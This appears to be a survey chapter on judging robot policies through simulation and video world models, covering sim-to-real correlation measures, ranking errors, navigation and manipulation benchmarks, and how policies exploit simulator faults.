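*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that trustworthy evidence about what robot programs do remains hard to get, although the programs themselves are becoming easy to write. Even in simulation, some of that evidence takes a lot of computing. Each run of Eurekaverse, a system in which a language model writes training environments, costs about $15 in model fees and occupies eight graphics processors for 24 hours. Automatic judges also make mistakes. In one test of 13 programs that used AI models to judge whether a robot had completed a task, the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. An agent that relied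 on such a judge would sometimes keep a bad repair or discard a good one.

SimEX shortens the work on hardware by needing fewer trials, and ENPIRE shortens it by using more robots. With eight robots instead of one, ENPIRE's agents solved the block-pushing task in about two hours instead of five, and the pin-insertion task in about 40 minutes instead of more than an hour and a half. The work went about two and a half times as fast, but the total robot time for the block task rose from about 5 hours to 16.

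However, the robots sometimes stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to respond. In larger teams, the agents spent more time summarizing one another's work, so each robot was used for a smaller share of the time. Faster language models would reduce these delays.

They would help less with the final test of a finished policy. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure. At two minutes per trial, roughly the pace of SimEX's practice trials, that is ten hours on one robot, or 75 minutes on eight. If the robot fails and the agent changes the policy, the count starts again.

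## Indoor navigation and whether simulator scores predict real ones

Each round of the outer loop ends with a choice between versions of a policy. Real trials are slow, so engineers often choose by simulated score, as Eureka does when it keeps the best of 16 rewards. This works only if the policy that does better in simulation also does better on the robot. Otherwise, a round can replace a policy with one that scores higher in simulation but does worse on the robot.

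A large performance gap does not necessarily spoil the choice. Let e_A and e_B be the simulator's errors for policies A and B, meaning the simulated score minus the real one. Then

simulated lead of A over B = real lead of A over B + (e_A − e_B)

If the simulator underestimates both policies' real scores by 30 points, the difference between their scores is still correct. The ranking is wrong only when the simulator's errors for the two policies differ by more than the real difference between their scores.

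### Matching averages in the wrong order

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed judging a simulator by how well its scores predict real ones, not by how realistic it looks. Their measure is the Pearson correlation between the simulated scores sᵢ and the real scores rᵢ of several policies:

correlation = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² )

Here s̄ and r̄ are the average scores. The correlation is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It is negative if policies that do better in simulation tend to do worse on the robot.

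Suppose engineers test five policies on a robot and in two simulators:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 75% | 40% |
| C | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| D | 75% | 65% | 45% |
| E | 65% | 60% | 35% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Simulator 1 gets the average exactly right, but its correlation is −0.3. The products in the formula's numerator are −100, 0, 0, −25 and 50, which add up to −75, and both sums of squares are 250, so the correlation is −75/250. An engineer who trusted this simulator would pick A, the worst policy on the robot. Simulator 2 scores every policy 30 points too low, but its correlation is 1, and an engineer who trusted it would pick C, the best.

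### Nine policies in a room and its digital copy

Kadian and colleagues tested navigation with LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot had to reach a given point in a room using a camera and its own position, but no map. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

The team set up cardboard obstacles in a laboratory of 6.5 by 10 metres, scanned the room in three dimensions and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator for training agents to find their way around buildings. They did this for three arrangements of obstacles. They then ran nine policies, which differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used to train them, on the same routes in the real room and in its simulated copy. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

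Besides the success rate, the team used SPL (success weighted by path length). A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken.

With the settings of a 2019 navigation contest, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. Simulated SPL put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

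One cause was that Habitat let an agent that drove into a wall at an angle slide along it instead of stopping. Many game engines do this because it makes steering smoother for human players. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line passed through the wall. The agents learned to take shortcuts by pushing against obstacles, and some of their paths measured shorter than the shortest possible route. This failed on the real robot, LoCoBot, because it stops when its bump sensors touch something.

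The SPL scores of four of the policies show the effect:

| Sensor | Sliding in training | Real robot | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth camera | No | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth estimated from colour images | No | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Colour camera | Yes | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Depth estimated from colour images | Yes | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

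With sliding allowed, the last two policies scored higher than the second in simulation but did worse on the robot. The policy that did best on the robot also scored highest in simulation, but by only 0.01.

The team then tried the simulator with and without sliding, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had no sliding and no movement error. It raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and cut the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 9 to 5.

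### Tuning a simulator on the policies it will judge

The new correlations probably overstate how well the simulator would rank other policies. Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings and measured its correlation on the same nine policies they had used to choose it. The same selection bias makes the best of 100 drawer-opening policies look better than it is.

The bias can be large with so few policies. If 22 simulators produced scores unrelated to the real ones and to one another, the highest correlation across nine policies would average about 0.64. The bias was smaller in Habitat because neighbouring noise levels give similar scores. But even without selection, a correlation of 0.844 from nine policies is consistent with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97.

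The real robot stops on contact, which is a good reason to turn off sliding regardless of the correlation. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) kept it off in later navigation tests. The case for removing simulated movement error is weaker, because real robots do not move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their error model did not match LoCoBot's true errors.

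That model still seems to have been useful for training. For all three kinds of sensor, the policy trained with the full amount of movement error did better on the real robot than the one trained with half. With the depth camera, for example, SPL was 0.74 with the full amount and 0.59 with half. The best simulator settings for training a policy may therefore differ from the best settings for judging it.

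Engineers can check for this bias by tuning the simulator on some policies and then using it to predict how others will rank. The second group should include policies that behave differently from the first. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a fault in the simulator. A new policy trained in the tuned simulator is especially likely to exploit a fault, because training tends to find them. A correlation between simulated and real scores measured in one round of the outer loop may no longer hold a few rounds later.

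### When less detailed physics transfers better

Several of the same researchers later questioned whether a navigation simulator needs detailed physics. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies for three four-legged robots, including Boston Dynamics' Spot. Once a second, the policy takes in a depth image and sets the robot's walking and turning speeds. A separate controller moves the legs.

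The policies were trained in two versions of the simulation. The detailed version simulated the legs, joint torques and contact with the floor 240 times a second. The simple version left out legs, friction and balance. It calculated where the robot would be after one second at the commanded speed and moved it straight there unless something was in the way.

The policies steered the real Spot across a furnished office lobby they had not seen in training. Each real success rate comes from 15 runs, in which each of three policies ran five routes once.

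| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real Spot | Times close to an obstacle, per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed physics, Habitat | 60% | 40% | 41.2 |
| Detailed physics, iGibson (another simulator) | 20% | 67% | 12.9 |
| Simple motion, Habitat | 93% | 100% | 3.1 |

Of the two sets of policies trained with detailed physics, Habitat's succeeded three times as often as iGibson's in simulation but less often on the robot.

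One reason for the result is the simple simulator's speed. It produced 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the detailed one produced 50 million in seven and would need 70 days to match it. With the extra training, a policy trained on simple motion did 12 percentage points better than one trained on detailed physics, even when the test used detailed physics.

The other reason is that a detailed simulator contains more false details for policies to learn. Policies trained for one of the smaller robots with Habitat's detailed physics succeeded 49.8% of the time in Habitat but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both use the same physics engine. The problem was worse for Spot because its manufacturer keeps the walking controller secret, so Truong and colleagues had to simulate a different one. Unlike the real controller, the simulated one could become unstable at high speed, and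 the policies learned to command low speeds. The experiments do not show how much each reason contributed, since no policy was trained with detailed physics for 500 million steps.

Adding a little accurate detail to the simple simulator did help. The team recorded 6,000 differences between Spot's commanded and actual speeds and added random errors of the same size to the simulation. All the real runs still succeeded, and the average SPL rose from about 0.83 to as much as 0.89.

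Training with simple motion should fail when the robot does not go roughly where the policy directs it. Truong and colleagues relied on a good walking controller, which Spot already had. The method also cannot teach walking or handling objects with fingers, because those skills depend on forces it leaves out, as ANYmal's fall with an idealized motor model showed. Its speed advantage has probably shrunk too, now that graphics processors can simulate thousands of walking robots at once.

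Scanned rooms can also lack things that matter in a real building. Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, had the robot Spot search a university floor for objects such as a fridge or a laptop. Operators stopped two trials when the robot tried to walk through glass. Kadian and colleagues had avoided such problems by using cardboard boxes that the sensors could easily detect. Spot succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (45.5%), compared with 53.9% in simulated homes, but this difference could be chance, and the real and simulated tests used different buildings and objects.

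### Testing robot arms in simulation

Engineers now train many robot-arm policies on real demonstrations and use the simulator only to test them. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a set of simulated tests for this purpose, called SIMPLER. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm, and adjusted the simulated joints until the arm followed recorded real movements. Adjusting the joints did not require the policies' success rates, so it avoided one way a simulator can become tuned to the policies it is used to test.

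Pearson correlation has two drawbacks here. It penalizes a simulator that ranks the policies correctly if its scores aren't linearly related to the real ones, and small measurement errors can change it a lot when the policies are about equally good. SIMPLER therefore adds a second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, this takes the largest difference in real success between that policy and any other that the simulator placed on the wrong side of it. MMRV is the average of these differences, and 0 means a perfect ranking. For Simulator 1 in the earlier example, the differences for A to E are 20, 10, 20, 15 and 5 points, so MMRV is 14 points, or 0.14.

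Across six policies and three kinds of task, SIMPLER's scores had an average correlation of 0.924 with real-world scores and an MMRV of 0.056. The whole study, including a second robot, covered about 1,500 test episodes. Ranking the policies by how closely they predicted the actions in held-out demonstrations, a common shortcut, gave a correlation of only 0.308. Randomizing the appearance of the simulated scenes and averaging the results gave 0.778, so it was less useful for judging finished policies than matching the real scene, although randomization had helped OpenAI train its vision networks.

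The six policies were fairly easy to tell apart because they included one from the start of training and one that had finished training. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) made a harder comparison, among five recent policies that take camera images and written instructions. It used nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones, and varied the scenes in several ways to test how the changes affected the policies' performance.

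| Simulator | Average correlation | Average MMRV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The averages combine very different results across test conditions. With reworded instructions, VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real-robot tests. But the policy that came second in VLA-Arena came last on the robot when the lighting was changed or the images were blurred. The real-robot order is also uncertain, because with five runs on each of nine tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is enough to reverse the order of policies with similar ability.

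SIMPLER's lower result came from a different robot, tasks and policies, so it does not contradict the original study. It shows that a correlation measured on one set of policies may not apply to another. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) also tested SIMPLER's simulator, using five policies, and found a Kendall's τ of 0.60. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of policies ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so two of the ten pairs were wrong.

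A simulator can also rank two policies correctly even when its estimates of their success rates are far off. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and object. The simulation ranked them correctly in eight of the nine, although its success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 31 percentage points.

In *Real-is-Sim*, Abou-Chakra, Sun and colleagues (2025) kept a simulator running while the real arm worked. The policy controls the simulated arm and the real arm copies it, while camera images correct the positions of the simulated objects 60 times a second. To test a policy without the robot, engineers switch off the copying and the corrections. The paper compares four versions of one policy, saved at different points in training, at pushing a T-shaped block into place. The versions ranked in the same order in simulation as they did in 60 real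 trials each. The latest version wasn't always the best, so engineers can use this kind of test to choose which one to keep. However, the comparison covers only one task, and a simulated run counted as a success when the policy's own measure of progress exceeded 90%.

### Testing policies inside generated video

Building a simulated scene takes work, and cloth and liquids remain hard to simulate. A video world model avoids both problems by learning from recordings. It generates the camera images that should follow from the current images and the robot's next movements. The policy uses the generated images as it would real ones to choose the next movements, and the process repeats.

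In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the company's Veo video model to a two-armed robot and compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The model ranked the policies accurately in familiar scenes but predicted success rates that were too low. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did badly and were harder to tell apart. The model also made mistakes when simulating contact with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score the videos.

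The team also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour, a task that does not require an accurate ranking. In one generated scene, a robot told to quickly grab a block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers then set up both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

Papers on other world models have also reported high correlations. *SC3-Eval* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.929 for seven policies, with an MMRV of 0.119. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877, with 20 real trials per policy. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95, but for only three policies on four tasks. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), the comparison uses only five real trials per policy and task, so one lucky success changes a success rate by 20 percentage points.

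Most recordings of robots show tasks going well, so a world model trained on them has few examples of failure and may show a missed grasp as a successful one. *WALL-SS* (2026) measured how often this happens in 600 pairs of real and generated runs. Of the 332 real failures, 45 (13.6%) became successes in the generated video.

If the world model turned failures into successes equally often for every policy, their ranking would stay the same. But suppose policy A succeeds 50% of the time in reality and policy B 45%. If the world model turns 5% of A's failures and 30% of B's into successes, A scores 52.5% and B 61.5%. A policy whose failures look almost like successes, for instance because it closes its gripper just beside the object, would gain the most. *ProWorld* trains on failures to avoid such overestimates. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had no videos of failures for *Beyond Successful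 Robot Demonstrations*, so they altered the movements in successful recordings and rewarded the model for generating plausible results.

World models are also slow. *SC3-Eval* needs 2.3 seconds on a data-centre GPU for each short stretch of video, while physics simulators can run faster than real time. For now, this limits how many versions of a policy engineers can test with *SC3-Eval*.

### A good judge can be a bad place to train

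A world model that ranks existing policies well may still mislead a policy trained in it. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, showed this on a walking task and a running task, with an ordinary physics simulator standing in for reality. They trained 45 policies for each task and a world model to predict the policies' scores. The model ranked about 98% of policy pairs correctly for the running task and 90% for the walking task.

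They then trained ten policies for each task further inside the world model. True performance fell by an average of 22 points on the running task, where the original policies had scored 40 to 116, and by 29 points on the walking task, where they had scored 24 to 171. Predicted performance did not rise on average, so the policies had not simply learned to exploit the model. The extra training probably took them into situations where the model's predictions were poor.

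As the number of candidate policies grew from 8 to 32, the one with the highest predicted score fell further behind the best one available on the walking task, but came closer to it on the running task, where the model was more accurate.

Engineers can combine the two kinds of test by using the model's scores to decide which policies to try for real. Ariq and Ahmad compared such a method with one that used only real tests. For the walking task, the combined method chose better policies with 16 or 32 real episodes, but real tests alone did better with 64.
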